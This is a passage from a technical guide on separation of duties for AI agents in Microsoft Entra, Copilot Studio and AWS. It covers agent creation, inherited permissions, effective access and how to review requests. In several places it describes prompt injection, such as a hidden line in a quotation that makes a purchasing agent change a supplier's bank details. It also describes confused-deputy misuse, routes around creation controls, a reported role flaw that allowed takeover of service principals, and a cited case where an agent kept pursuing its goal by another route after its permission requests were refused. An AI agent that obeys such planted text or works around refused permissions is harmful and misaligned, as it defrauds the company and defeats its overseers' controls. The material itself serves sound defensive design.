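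The default is less risky than it sounds because a new identity normally starts without access to anything valuable. The clerk could create an account for her purchasing agent, but only a Privileged Role Administrator could let the agent read the company's mail on its own. Microsoft has long treated ordinary applications much the same way. By default, any employee can register one, but someone else has to consent to its more powerful permissions.

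Still, the change removes one of two checks. The person who grants the permissions may now be the first to look at the agent, and may assume someone has already approved its creation. The change will probably also add to agent sprawl. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, since its launch in May. A company that wants to approve agents before they get an account should turn the setting off.

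Turning it off has a narrower effect than its name suggests. Topedia Blog explains that existing blueprints remain, people can still create identities from them, and apps and agents can still create identities. The rules for creating agents in other Microsoft products, such as Foundry and Security Copilot, don't change.

Companies should also check who can turn the setting back on. Any Cloud Application Administrator can do so, opening agent creation to the whole company. People with this role therefore count as platform administrators and should not also approve agents. Microsoft lists the role among those that manage agents' accounts, but Compass Security found that people with it had no control over those accounts.

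### A blueprint's owner needs no role

Whoever creates a blueprint automatically becomes the owner of both the blueprint and its principal. Microsoft says owners can create agent identities from the blueprint without holding any Agent ID role.

Suppose the clerk creates a blueprint on November 10 and the company turns the setting off on December 1. She can't make a second blueprint, but she still owns the first and can keep creating identities from it. The same applies to an Agent ID Developer who moves to another department and loses the role. The owner needs a tool with permission to create identities on a user's behalf, so the company can narrow this route by withdrawing that permission. It should also list every blueprint created since late October and decide who should own each one.

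Ownership may bring more power than Microsoft's documentation suggests. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of whether a particular role, ownership relationship or program permission allowed a particular action on agents' accounts, and the action succeeded in only 60. Blueprint owners, however, could do everything the firm tried on a blueprint, including adding passwords and other owners. According to Microsoft's documentation, adding a password requires the Agent ID Administrator role. Sponsors could only add more sponsors.

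If owners still have this power, the clerk can create a blueprint, give it a password and make a colleague its co-owner without asking anyone. Compass Security published its tests in June 2026, when creating a blueprint still required a role. The new default may have given the same power to every employee.

In one of the firm's demonstrations, a blueprint owner with no administrative role became a Global Administrator, who controls the whole tenant. This was possible because somebody had given an agent made from that blueprint permission to assign roles. Microsoft blocks many powerful roles and permissions for agents, but it did not block that one when the firm tested. Whoever granted the permission presumably meant it for the agent, but in effect also gave it to the blueprint's owner.

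The builder should therefore stop being the owner before the agent receives any significant permissions. An administrator can replace the clerk as owner with someone in IT. Because an owner is optional, the administrator can also remove the clerk before the company finds a replacement.

### What Conditional Access leaves open

Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules, seems like the obvious place to stop unapproved agents. A company can use it to block all agent identities, admit only those it has approved, or block an agent whose behavior Microsoft rates as risky.

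The rules apply when an agent identity requests a token for a resource such as a mailbox. Microsoft warns that they don't apply when a blueprint requests a token to create agent identities. The new identity doesn't exist at that point, so a rule about agent identities has nothing to check. Microsoft says a blueprint can only create and remove agent identities in a tenant, so its token can't open a mailbox. That is probably why Microsoft left these requests out, but NIST classifies creating accounts as a privileged function.

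Conditional Access won't stop a thief who steals the purchasing blueprint's credential from using it to create new agent identities. It checks those identities when they try to read anything. A rule that blocks every agent except the approved ones will stop them, but a rule that blocks a list of known bad agents won't, because the new ones aren't on the list. Rules that apply to a blueprint cover all the identities made from it, including new ones.

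Even if the new accounts can't sign in, they remain in the directory until someone deletes them. Entra's audit logs record a new blueprint as "add application" and a new agent identity as "add service principal", the same labels used for ordinary software. According to Microsoft, the agentType field shows whether an agent was involved, so an alert has to check that field as well as the label.

Conditional Access rules for agent identities also don't apply when an agent uses a user's access to work on that user's behalf. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that Entra then applies the rules for that user. If the clerk may sign in from home, her agent can use her access from there too. A separate rule can stop people from signing in to agents at all, but it would also block approved agents.

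To prevent creation itself, a company has to block each way of creating agents separately. Microsoft's instructions are to turn off the new setting, remove the two Agent ID roles, including from people who activate them only when needed, and withdraw the permissions that let programs create agents. One of those permissions also lets software manage employees' accounts, so withdrawing it could break the system that sets up new hires.

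Outside vendors' agents are harder to exclude. Entra can't block employees from consenting to agents without also blocking their consent to ordinary applications. If blocking all consent is too disruptive, a company can leave it on and use Conditional Access to deny tokens to unapproved agents. Those agents' principals will remain in the tenant and can still create identities, but the identities can't sign in.

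### The administrator role that reached too far

Microsoft intended the Agent ID Administrator role for managing blueprints, blueprint principals, agent identities and other objects related to agents. In February 2026, Silverfort discovered that people with this role could also take control of service principals unrelated to agents and use all of their permissions. Backup software, security tools and programs that install updates often sign in with such service principals.

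In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with the role took over an account that had Global Administrator rights. About 99% of the customer tenants Silverfort examined contained at least one privileged service principal, a possible target for such a takeover. But few of these tenants had assigned the new role to anyone, so the flaw was probably more of a future risk than an immediate one for companies using Entra.

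Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1. Microsoft confirmed it on March 26 and completed a fix in all its cloud environments by April 9. The Hacker News reports that Entra now returns a "Forbidden" error for such attempts. Silverfort benefits from alarming findings, but Microsoft's confirmation and the bounty it paid leave little doubt that the flaw was real.

According to Silverfort, this happened because Microsoft built agent identities on top of service principals, and a permission meant for agent identities also worked on other service principals. The mistake was easier to overlook because Entra's admin interface didn't label the role as privileged, although the documentation did. An administrator could reasonably have given the role to the clerk so that she could manage her own agents.

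The fix removed the excess power, but the role is still powerful within its intended limits. In Compass Security's later tests, Agent ID Administrators could do everything the firm tried on a blueprint, and so could AI Administrators, whose main job is managing Microsoft Copilot. Either could add a credential to a blueprint and act as its agents. An administrator who was never given permission to pay suppliers could therefore do so through an agent that has it.

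Nobody with either role should therefore build or approve agents, and someone who holds neither should decide who gets them. A builder who needs to create blueprints can have the narrower Agent ID Developer role. Silverfort recommends alerts for new owners and new credentials on important service principals. These alerts should go to a security team that doesn't include the agent administrators, because an administrator who receives the only alert about her own actions can ignore it.

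### How other platforms compare

The Microsoft 365 admin center has broader controls, which let administrators choose which types of agents the company allows, who can use them, who can share them and which standard policies apply to new ones. Microsoft says that by default, every type of agent is allowed and every user can use and share agents.

In February 2026, a Microsoft employee explained that a single control governed both using and creating agents, with no supported way to let people run agents while preventing them from making their own. The employee suggested enabling agents only for chosen groups and restricting company-wide sharing. Restricting sharing comes closer to separation of duties, because employees can build agents for themselves but need someone else's involvement before colleagues can use them.

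Agent 365's registry may not show everything people have created. Microsoft's recommended development tools register an agent automatically. According to Microsoft, a developer who creates a blueprint directly through Graph must register it separately, and it may not appear in the registry until then. Administrators should therefore compare the registry with Entra's list of blueprints.

Copilot Studio gives every new agent an Entra identity, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that companies can't opt out. This makes agents easier to find, but it also means that employees who have never heard of blueprints are creating agent identities. To limit creation, a company has to withhold licenses or access to environments, the separate workspaces in which people build. A company that wants to leave building open but restrict launches can use a data policy to block publication.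 Employees can then still build agents, but nobody can chat with them.

By contrast, new users of Amazon Web Services (AWS) have no permissions by default, so they can't create agents until an administrator allows it. The creator then chooses the role that the agent runs under. In AWS, a role is an identity with a defined set of permissions.

AWS limits that choice with a permission called iam:PassRole. A user needs it to pass a role to a service, and an administrator can specify which roles it covers. A finance administrator might prepare one role that can only read quotations and another that can place orders. If the administrator lets the clerk pass only the first, she can still create agents, but none of them will be able to place orders.

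The limit fails if an administrator lets the clerk pass every role, because she could then create an agent with more permissions than she has and tell it what to do. It also fails if she can edit the approved roles or create new ones. For example, she could add payments to the role for reading quotations. AWS's log, CloudTrail, has no separate entry for passing a role, so a reviewer has to look for the role in the logged request that created the agent.

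| Platform | Who can create by default | Must an administrator approve each new agent? | Can the company block self-approval? | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Any user | No | Partly, by giving creation and the granting of permissions to different people | Every new blueprint and identity, with the labels for ordinary software |
| Microsoft 365 admin center | Everyone who may use agents (as of February 2026) | No | Partly, by restricting who can share | The agents in the Agent 365 registry |
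| Copilot Studio | Anyone with a license and access to an environment | Not to build one | Partly, with a policy against publishing | The Entra identity of each new agent |
| AWS | Nobody until an administrator allows it | No | Partly, by limiting which roles builders can pass, edit or create | The creation request and the role it names |

None of these defaults requires a second person to approve a new agent. The platforms can keep a builder from granting access or reaching a wide audience, but a company that wants someone to review each agent has to add that step itself. The platform settings then make the review harder to skip.

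### Routes around every gate

A builder who can't create a blueprint may be able to register an ordinary application and run the agent under that, where it is harder to recognize as an agent. By default, Microsoft lets every employee register applications and manage the credentials of those they own. Some Microsoft products may also fall back to ordinary service principals if a company disables agent identities. A company that turns off blueprint creation should normally turn off application registration as well, and give the Application Developer role to developers who still need to register applications.

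Hiding the admin pages doesn't restrict who can create agents. Entra has a switch that keeps ordinary users out of its administration portal, but Microsoft warns that this isn't a security measure, because users can still reach the same data with command-line tools or through Graph. A company should test a restriction by trying to create an agent through each route from an ordinary account.

Unless the company has restricted it, employees may also be able to create a new tenant. The creator becomes the new tenant's Global Administrator, and the tenant inherits none of the company's settings. The clerk could build agents there under her own rules. The agents wouldn't automatically have access to the company's data, but she could upload the quotations or consent to a connection between the two tenants. An administrator can see the new tenant's creation in the original tenant's audit log.

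Local agents bypass the platforms. The clerk can buy an API key from a model vendor with her own credit card and put it in a script on her laptop. Her employer can manage the company's accounts and keys through the same vendor's administrator console, but not a key she bought privately. If the script works through a browser where she is already signed in to the finance system, it needs no blueprint, agent identity or new permission.

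Controls on the laptop or the network may catch such a script, but they have the same gaps that make these agents hard to find. The finance system can also limit what any user does, and the clerk's limits apply to her script too. If the system requires a second person to confirm every change to a supplier's bank details, the script can't change them alone. But if it lets the clerk place orders of up to $5,000 without confirmation, it will accept the same orders from her script, possibly hundreds in an hour.

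## Granting permissions to a new agent

A new agent usually starts with little access, so the harm it can do depends mainly on what people grant it afterwards. The decision to grant access should be separate from the decision to build the agent, and should belong to the system owner, the person responsible for a system and its data. For the finance system, that might be the finance administrator. The agent's owner, who administers the agent, is a separate role.

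### Why the builder shouldn't decide

A builder usually judges a permission by whether the agent works. An agent fails if it has too little access but still works if it has too much, so builders have a reason to ask for more than they need. Microsoft (2026) describes teams that grant broader access than they intended, move on and rarely revisit it. A finance administrator, by contrast, knows that permission to edit a supplier also covers its bank details, and has to deal with the consequences of a wrong payment. *Conflict Rules Configuration*, a published set of rules for separating roles on agent platforms, accordingly treats creating a connection and approving it as conflicting roles.

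However, each system owner sees only one system. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. One person might let the purchasing agent answer suppliers' emails and another might let it read the contract archive, without either deciding that an agent suppliers can write to should also have access to their competitors' prices. Every system owner therefore needs the power to refuse, and the risk reviewer needs to see the complete list of permissions.

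The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving a new agent restricted access at first and widening it in phases. The purchasing agent could spend its first month reading quotations and drafting orders. The finance administrator could then compare the drafts with the clerk's own orders before letting the agent place orders.

### Three ways to give an agent access

An agent can act with its user's access, with credentials its builder stored, or under its own identity. The choice affects who can misuse the access and what an investigator would later find in the finance system's log.

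| Arrangement | Who can misuse it | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's access | The user, or an outsider whose hidden instruction the agent follows, up to the limits of the user's permissions | The user, and the agent only if the system records both |
| The builder's stored credentials | Anyone who can use the agent, up to the limits of the builder's permissions | The builder, whoever gave the instruction |
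| The agent's own identity | Anyone who can direct or reconfigure the agent, up to the limits of its permissions | The agent, but often not the person behind it |

Stored credentials are the worst of the three for separation of duties. The builder signs in once while connecting the agent, and the platform keeps the login or token. When the builder shares the agent, colleagues get that access too, without any system owner's approval. If a promotion gives the builder new permissions, the agent may get them as well. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* warns that shared credentials make it hard to tell who did something and can increase the damage if they are stolen. Okta, which sells identity software, recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's account.

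Some vendors already give each agent its own identity, as SAP (2026) says it does for the Joule Agents in its business software. But that identity doesn't by itself show who instructed the agent. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* points out that the log of an ordinary service account names the account but not the person who directed it. If four people can instruct the purchasing agent, the company needs a record of each instruction as well as each order the agent places.

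Agents may also share an identity. According to Microsoft, all unpublished agents in a Microsoft Foundry project sign in with the same identity, so a permission granted for one works for the others. Publishing an agent gives it its own identity, which makes publication a good time to reconsider what it should be able to access.

For work that a person requests and waits for, borrowed access is usually the safest choice because it adds nothing to what that person can already do. Forrester's *Identiverse 2026 Recap*, a report on an identity conference, recommends that the user delegate this access to an agent with a unique identity, so that the agent doesn't pass for the user. An agent that runs at night needs its own permissions, which somebody has to grant.

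### Access packages

In Entra, a company can manage these grants through access packages, which bundle permissions with rules about who may request them, who must approve the request and when the access ends. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* argues that permissions granted to agents outside a package bypass approval and never expire.

An administrator chooses the permissions in a package, sets one, two or three stages of approval, and names the approvers for each stage. Microsoft explains that packages belong to catalogs, and that a company can delegate a finance catalog to someone on the finance team, who then creates its packages and manages approvals. Delegating the catalog lets the system owner make the decision. Only a Global Administrator can set up a package that includes directory roles or API permissions, but finance staff can still be its approvers.

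Microsoft describes three ways for an agent to get a package:

- The agent requests the package itself, through its software.
- The agent's sponsor requests it on the agent's behalf.
- An administrator assigns it directly.

An agent's request for permissions grants nothing until an approver accepts it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, which is compatible with letting them make requests that a person has to approve. Still, a hidden instruction in a quotation could make the purchasing agent request payment rights and write a plausible justification, so the approver should be able to see that no person initiated the request. Microsoft's instructions also open the package to "All agents", so other agents in the tenant may be able to request it too, including any that the company hasn't approved.

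When the sponsor makes the request, at least one person has judged that the agent needs the access. The agent's owner can also request a package for it, so the clerk could make the request herself if she owns her agent. If the company names "the manager" as approver for every package, the head of purchasing could approve his own request, because he is both the clerk's manager and the agent's sponsor.

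Direct assignment is quick, but it gives an administrator the most power. It is unclear from Microsoft's description whether a direct assignment also goes to the package's approvers. If it doesn't, a single administrator can grant an agent everything in the package. In that case, the company should limit who can make direct assignments and alert the system owner each time.

Access from a package can have an end date. As that date approaches, Entra notifies the agent's sponsor, who can request an extension if the package allows one. The extension can require another approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is a sensible default for forgotten agents, but it could also stop the purchasing agent's orders if the head of purchasing is on holiday and misses the notice.

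Access packages can add agents to security groups and give them directory roles and API permissions, but not SAP roles, SharePoint site roles or roles that an application defines for itself. If the company's finance system runs on SAP, the finance administrator will probably have to grant the agent's role there directly, and the company will need another way to record the approval and set an end date.

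An approver can't assume that a permission is safe just because Entra allows it. Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions, and Entra blocked only 97. The firm judged six of the 944 allowed permissions to be dangerous to the whole tenant, and some had much the same effect as permissions that Entra had blocked.

### Permissions inherited from a blueprint

An agent can also receive permissions that nobody requested for it. Entra lets agents inherit permissions from their blueprint, so an administrator doesn't have to approve the same access for every copy.

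Microsoft sets two conditions for this. The blueprint's developer has to mark a resource, such as Microsoft Graph, as inheritable, and an administrator has to grant a permission for that resource to the blueprint's account in the tenant, the blueprint principal. Every existing and future agent made from the blueprint in that tenant then has the permission:

agent's permissions = permissions granted to the agent + permissions inherited from its blueprint

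Under the "all allowed" option, agents inherit every permission that an administrator grants to the blueprint principal for that resource, including any granted later. They don't receive permissions that exist for the resource but haven't been granted. Each grant therefore applies to the whole group of agents.

Suppose a company has made 12 purchasing agents from one blueprint, and all of them can read mail. In March one department asks for its agent to send mail too, and an administrator, considering only that agent, grants the permission to the blueprint principal. All 12 agents can then send mail, and so can a thirteenth that someone creates from the blueprint in April.

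Microsoft's advice on limiting inherited permissions is inconsistent. Its management guide recommends starting with "enumerated scopes", which pass on only the permissions the developer has listed. But Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, which seems to be newer, offers only "all allowed" or "none" for each resource. A company that can't list permissions individually can choose "none" and grant them to each agent separately. Microsoft suggests this for agents with powerful permissions, so that each installation requires a new decision.

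An Agent ID Developer can change the inheritance settings on blueprints he or she owns, which matters for separation of duties. Under Microsoft's two conditions, a builder could turn on inheritance after an administrator grants a permission, and so pass it to every agent made from the blueprint. The builder, not the administrator, would then have decided how widely the permission applied. An outside vendor controls these settings on its own blueprints. Compass Security also found that someone with the vendor's credential could create new agents in a customer's tenant, and that these agents inherited the permissions the customer had already granted.

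Inherited permissions are easy to overlook. Microsoft says they don't appear on the agent in Entra's admin center, only in the tokens the agent receives when it runs. Semperis' *Exploring the Microsoft Graph data model* found that a preview version of Graph shows them but the standard version doesn't, so an audit tool that isn't built to check for them may miss part of what an agent can do. Anyone filling in the permissions field of the agent register has to check the blueprint and its principal as well as the agent.

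Inheritance also undermines expiry dates. If the purchasing agent gets a permission from both an access package and its blueprint, it keeps the permission after the package expires.

### Effective access

Someone who can direct or reconfigure an agent can use the agent's access as well as their own. Conflict checks usually examine one identity at a time, so they can miss conflicts between the two sets of permissions, even when the list of the agent's permissions is complete and accurate.

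Suppose Ana maintains supplier records at the manufacturing company and may create suppliers. Company rules bar anyone with that permission from also releasing payments. Ana builds an agent to handle routine invoices, and the agent has its own account with permission to release payments. The company's software checks both accounts.

| Who is checked | Can create suppliers | Can release payments | Result |
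|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Passes |
| Ana's agent | No | Yes | Passes |
| Ana and her agent together | Yes | Yes | Breaks the rule |

Ana can now register a company that doesn't exist, enter her cousin's bank account, submit an invoice and have her agent pay it. Clark and Wilson's purchasing rules were meant to prevent this fraud. The log makes it harder to spot, because it shows that Ana created the supplier and a different account paid it. An auditor could easily take this as evidence that the separation worked.

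The check should therefore use a person's effective access, meaning the person's own permissions plus those of every agent that the person controls. If P(u) is the set of permissions that person u holds, and a₁ to aₙ are the agents that u controls, then:

effective access of u = P(u) ∪ P(a₁) ∪ … ∪ P(aₙ)

P(a) has to include what agent a inherits from its blueprint. The rule for Ana's company becomes:

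for every person u: effective access of u does not contain both "create supplier" and "release payment"

An agent that borrows its user's access adds nothing to this total. If Ana's agent could work only with her own permissions, it could not release payments. An agent with stored credentials uses its builder's permissions, so the effective access of everyone who uses the agent has to include them.

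An agent's owner controls it, and so does anyone who can edit its instructions or tools. A blueprint's owner may be able to act as any agent made from it, so the owner's effective access should include the permissions of all those agents. A sponsor who never uses the agent can be left out of the group that controls it, but a sponsor who requests more access for it deserves a closer look.

People who can only chat with an agent are harder to classify. Ana's colleague may be able to ask the agent for a payment, but its instructions might limit it to paying invoices that match a recorded delivery. This gives some protection against the colleague but none against Ana, who can delete the instruction. Since prompt injection can also defeat instructions, a company should count users as controllers whenever the agent can spend money or change important records. But neither Ana nor her colleague can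 use the agent to bypass limits that the finance system enforces.

Taken literally, the definition also makes nearly every platform administrator a violator, because an administrator can take over almost any agent. A company cannot remove that power completely, but it can deny those administrators access to the finance system.

The simplest remedy for Ana is to give control of the agent to a colleague who can't create suppliers. If she has to keep it, the finance system could refuse certain payments:

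for every payment that agent a releases: the person who created the supplier does not control a

Ana's agent could then pay suppliers that other people had registered, but not those she had registered herself. The finance system would need an up-to-date list of who controls each agent, which it is unlikely to have today.

### An agent that two people share

Ben works in accounts payable. He can release payments but can't create suppliers, while Ana can create suppliers but can't release payments. They set up an agent to coordinate their work, and each stores a login in it. Either can now tell the agent to use the other's access, so each effectively has both sets of permissions, P(Ana) ∪ P(Ben). Neither account has gained any permissions, so a check of the two employees would find no conflict.

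The organization could instead limit the agent to permissions that Ana and Ben both have. This is safe, but the agent could not create suppliers or release payments, the tasks it was created for. A better design gives the agent only the access of the person making the current request. Even then, Ana might leave a note in the shared conversation that leads the agent to act with Ben's permissions during his next request. In addition, South observed in 2025 that no popular protocol supports agents that act for several people with different levels of permission.

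Each person who gains control of an agent needs a separate check. If the payment agent passes the check with Ben as its owner and he then makes Ana a co-owner, the company has the original problem again, even though neither of them nor the agent has received a new permission. The check has to run when a person or an agent gets a permission and when control of an agent changes. It also has to run when a blueprint gets a permission, because that can put many people in breach at once.

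### An agent with more power than its users

Ana has some authority in the finance system, but an agent can also give power to someone who has none. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A trainee could ask it what the directors are meeting about on Thursday, and the bot would have the access to answer. The trainee would be using the bot as a confused deputy, without stealing a password or changing a setting.

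The designers of such a bot may intend it to refuse. But the model then has to decide, in every conversation, whether the person asking is entitled to the answer, and a clever or merely unusual request may get through. It is more reliable to have the calendar system make that decision, with this rule:

what user u can do through agent a = P(u) ∩ P(a)

The agent can then do only what both it and the user have permission to do. The trainee sees only their own meetings, while a director who asks the same question gets a fuller answer.

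This rule doesn't work for agents meant to do things that their users can't. An IT support agent that resets passwords is useful because employees can't reset one another's. Such an agent needs a narrow permission and a check outside the model, such as confirming that employees are asking about their own accounts. An agent that can reset any password for anyone who asks effectively gives every employee an IT administrator's access.

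A supplier who can steer the purchasing agent through a quotation also has some of the agent's access. The company can't include every outsider who might send an email in its conflict checks, so it has to limit the agent's permissions.

### What identity governance products check

None of the major identity governance products seems to document a test of a person together with the agents that person controls. Their published rules mostly concern the conflicting access of one user:

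- SailPoint's *Separation of Duties Overview* says that its policies compare two lists of access and apply to "human identities". An older product's guide, SailPoint's *8.4 IdentityIQ Policy Management*, gives the example of roles that should not be combined "in a single identity", such as preparing and approving payments.
- Okta's *Separation of duties* explains that its software compares a request with the access the requester already has. If someone makes two conflicting requests at about the same time, the software may not warn about either, so Okta tells approvers to look at all of that person's open requests.
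- Ping Identity checks for conflicts when end users request access, and can also scan for existing violations on a schedule.
- Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* describes a check on whether a user already has an incompatible package or belongs to an incompatible group. It doesn't mention the agents that the user owns.

Vendors have started to include agents in separation-of-duties checks, but they appear to treat each agent as just another identity. SafePaaS, which sells access controls for SAP systems, applies rules such as "Create Vendor" versus "Release Payment" to AI identities and analyzes them like high-risk human accounts. This would catch an agent that could do both, but Ana's agent can do only one. SafePaaS also prevents people from receiving roles designed for AI. That would stop Ana from getting the agent's payment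 role herself, but she could still tell the agent to use it.

SailPoint may be closest. SailPoint's *Navigate 2026 product announcements* describe one tool that finds "toxic combinations" across people, machines and AI agents, and another that maps agents' owners and credentials. Together, the tools provide the data needed to calculate effective access. But it is unclear from the announcements whether SailPoint can detect a toxic combination split between a person and an agent, and the feature that blocks conflicts when access is requested belongs to the product for human accounts. In September, Okta (2026) announced a planned feature for tracking the permissions of developers and AI agents in AWS "while maintaining separation of duties", but didn't mention a test for such split combinations either. A buyer can settle the question by asking the vendor to set up Ana's case and show the alert.

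Until products do this, a company can calculate effective access itself. For the supplier rule, it needs a list of employees who can create suppliers, a list of agents that can release payments, and the names of those who control each agent. Anyone on the first list who controls an agent on the second violates the rule. With 300 employees on the first list and 20 agents on the second, checking takes at most 6,000 comparisons, which a spreadsheet can handle. Getting an accurate list of who controls each agent is harder.

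A company can also adapt Entra's existing check by putting everyone who controls a payment agent in a security group and marking the access package for creating suppliers as incompatible with that group. Entra will then refuse Ben if he requests the package. The check won't stop someone who already has the package from becoming a co-owner of the agent, and it fails if nobody updates the group when control of the agent changes.

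## Reviewing the request and getting a second approval

An approver who receives only an agent's name and a sentence about its purpose has almost no way to find a fault. The request has to include evidence that could lead to a refusal, and someone has to test the agent before the decision. A second approver can then catch some of what the first one misses, though usually less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest.

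### What the request has to contain

The request should supply most of the agent's register entry, including its purpose, permissions and version. The approver also needs to see how the agent works. ISACA suggests a delegation map, which shows the other agents and tools an agent can call, the credentials it uses at each stage and the points where its work passes into less trusted systems. A map of the purchasing agent might show that the clerk added a translation tool for German quotations, and that this tool sends every supplier's prices to an outside company.

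For each tool, ISACA wants an owner, a business reason, the data the tool can reach, its known side effects and an approved version. It also tells reviewers to look for hidden instructions in the tool's description, since the agent may read that text when it chooses a tool.

The request should also list prohibited actions. If it only states that the agent "compares quotations and places orders", a reader wouldn't know that the agent must never change a supplier's record, so nobody would test whether it can.

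The clerk can write the purpose and the prohibitions, but the list of permissions should come directly from the finance system and the agent platform. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to single actions. Its approval screen shows the tool, file and recipient recorded by a separate program, and never relies on the agent's description.

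### Tests before approval

The tests should run in a copy of the finance system, with the permissions that the agent will really have. For the purchasing agent, five kinds would cover most of the risk:

- **Ordinary work.** The agent handles 50 past purchases, and someone compares its choices with the clerk's.
- **Limits.** It receives a quotation for $5,001, one from a supplier whose contract has expired, and a $9,000 job that it could split into two orders.
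- **Hostile content.** A quotation contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account.
- **Credentials alone.** A tester signs in with the agent's credentials and tries each prohibited action directly, without the model. If the model refuses to edit bank details, that doesn't show that its credentials can't.
- **Stopping.** The head of purchasing disables the agent halfway through an order.

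ISACA also suggests checking the records by picking one finished piece of work and tracing it back through every step to the human request that started it.

The hostile tests need many repetitions because a model can respond differently to the same input. Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times when it tested coding agents for their resistance to hidden instructions. An agent that fails in 14% of runs still has about a one-in-20 chance of passing 20 in a row, and ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs.

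The clerk knows what her agent does well, so somebody else should choose the hostile tests. *Access Control and Segregation of Duties* (Control 2.8 in the framework for financial firms) also recommends running the same evaluation before and after a change of access and comparing the results.

### What each reviewer decides

A review works better when each reviewer gets a question that they can answer better than the others can. If three people all ask "Is this agent safe?", they will probably read the same page and give the same answer.

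| Reviewer | Question | Main evidence | A good reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business (the head of purchasing, as sponsor) | Is the task worth automating, and what would a mistake cost? | The comparison with past purchases | The agent often picks suppliers who deliver late |
| Data or system owner (the finance administrator) | Does the task need each of these permissions? | The permission list from the finance system | The agent can edit bank details |
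| Security | Could an outsider or a user make the agent do harm? | The delegation map and the hostile tests | A hidden instruction changes an order |

The approver then decides whether the company should accept the remaining risk. The sponsor's answer counts as support for the request, since he wants the agent. The approver should be free to refuse an agent that all three reviewers accept, but should not be able to overrule the finance administrator's refusal of a permission, because that would make the administrator's check merely advisory.

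### A request to refuse

Suppose the clerk submits version 2 of her agent, which matches her decisions on 46 of 50 past purchases and finds a cheaper supplier with a valid contract for the other four. The head of purchasing is delighted with these results.

The finance administrator reads the permission list and finds that the agent has a role called "supplier and order maintenance", which can edit bank details. The security reviewer sends the agent a quotation with a hidden line giving a new bank account for the supplier. In three of 100 runs, the agent updates the supplier's record, which in a real attack would send the next payment to a thief.

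The clerk adds "Never change bank details" to the instructions and repeats the test 100 times without a failure. The approver should still refuse, because an agent that fails once in every 100 runs on average would pass that test more than a third of the time, and a dishonest supplier can send as many quotations as it likes. The agent doesn't need the permission, so removing it wouldn't affect its work.

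The $5,000 limit also exists only in the agent's instructions, so the same kind of attack could raise it. The approver might reply: "I'm refusing this request because the finance role can edit bank details, which this task doesn't require, and nothing outside the agent enforces the spending limit. Please resubmit it with a role that can only create orders, and with limits set in the finance system." The clerk would know what to change from this reply, but not from one that cited only "security concerns."

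Version 3 has a role that can only create orders, and the finance system rejects any order that is $5,000 or more or would bring the daily total above $20,000. The finance administrator signs in as the agent, tries to edit a bank account and gets an error. The approver can now approve the request even though the model may still occasionally follow the hidden instruction, because the worst result is a bad order within a known limit.

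A refusal also has to cover every way the agent can reach the same data. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several of an agent's permission requests. The agent then continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the intended boundary. If the clerk's own login can edit bank details and the agent can use that login, a refusal that covers only the agent's finance role won't stop the agent from editing them.

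### Tying the approval to one version

The approver agreed to version 3, so the platform should switch on version 3 and nothing else. It can do this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the clerk submits her request, the platform saves a copy of the instructions, model version, tools, trigger and permissions and calculates its hash. It stores the approver's decision with that hash. At activation it calculates the hash again from the current settings:

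start only if hash(current version) = hash(approved version)

The clerk can keep editing a draft while she waits, but the edited draft has a different hash, so it isn't approved. Hossain and colleagues build a similar safeguard for single actions, which ties the approval to the exact details the reviewer saw and requires another check if those details change.

A hash covers only what is in the file. The agent's role can gain a new permission in the finance system without any change on the agent platform, so the platform has to fetch the permissions again instead of relying on the saved list. A vendor may also change a model or online tool without changing its name. For tools, ISACA recommends pinning the version so that it doesn't update automatically, and reviewing each update before use. If a company can't pin something, the requester should state this in the request so that the approver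 can consider it.

### The arithmetic of a second approver

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a faulty request with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². Usually the misses are related, because the two reviewers read the same form and have similar training. Let r be the correlation between their misses, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when both reviewers always miss the same faults. Then:

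probability that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. With p = 0.2, a single reviewer lets through 20% of faulty requests.

| Correlation r | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

The reviewers' misses are correlated because both rely on a form that doesn't show every fault. Suppose there are 100 faulty requests, and the form doesn't show the fault in ten of them. Both reviewers miss those ten. Each also misses ten of the other 90 at random, for a total of 20 each. About 11 requests get past both reviewers, the ten with hidden faults and about one other (90 × 1/9 × 1/9), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

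Adding a third reviewer who reads the same form would reduce the misses only from 11 to ten. But if the second reviewer also inspects the agent's live permissions and catches eight of the ten hidden faults, the pair would miss only about three. The company should therefore change what the second reviewer looks at before it adds a third reviewer.

The formula assumes that people work as carefully in pairs as they do alone. If both reviewers relax and each misses 45% instead of 20%, the two together still miss about 20%, even if their misses are unrelated, which is no better than one careful reviewer.

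### What hospitals found

The best evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a drug before one of them gives it. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a 2026 randomized trial, put 82 nurses through two-hour simulations with errors planted in some of the doses. A single nurse checked each dose in one condition, and two nurses checked it separately in the other.

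Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, double checks would have caught about 89%. In the formula, the result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between their misses, though reduced effort probably caused some of the shortfall.

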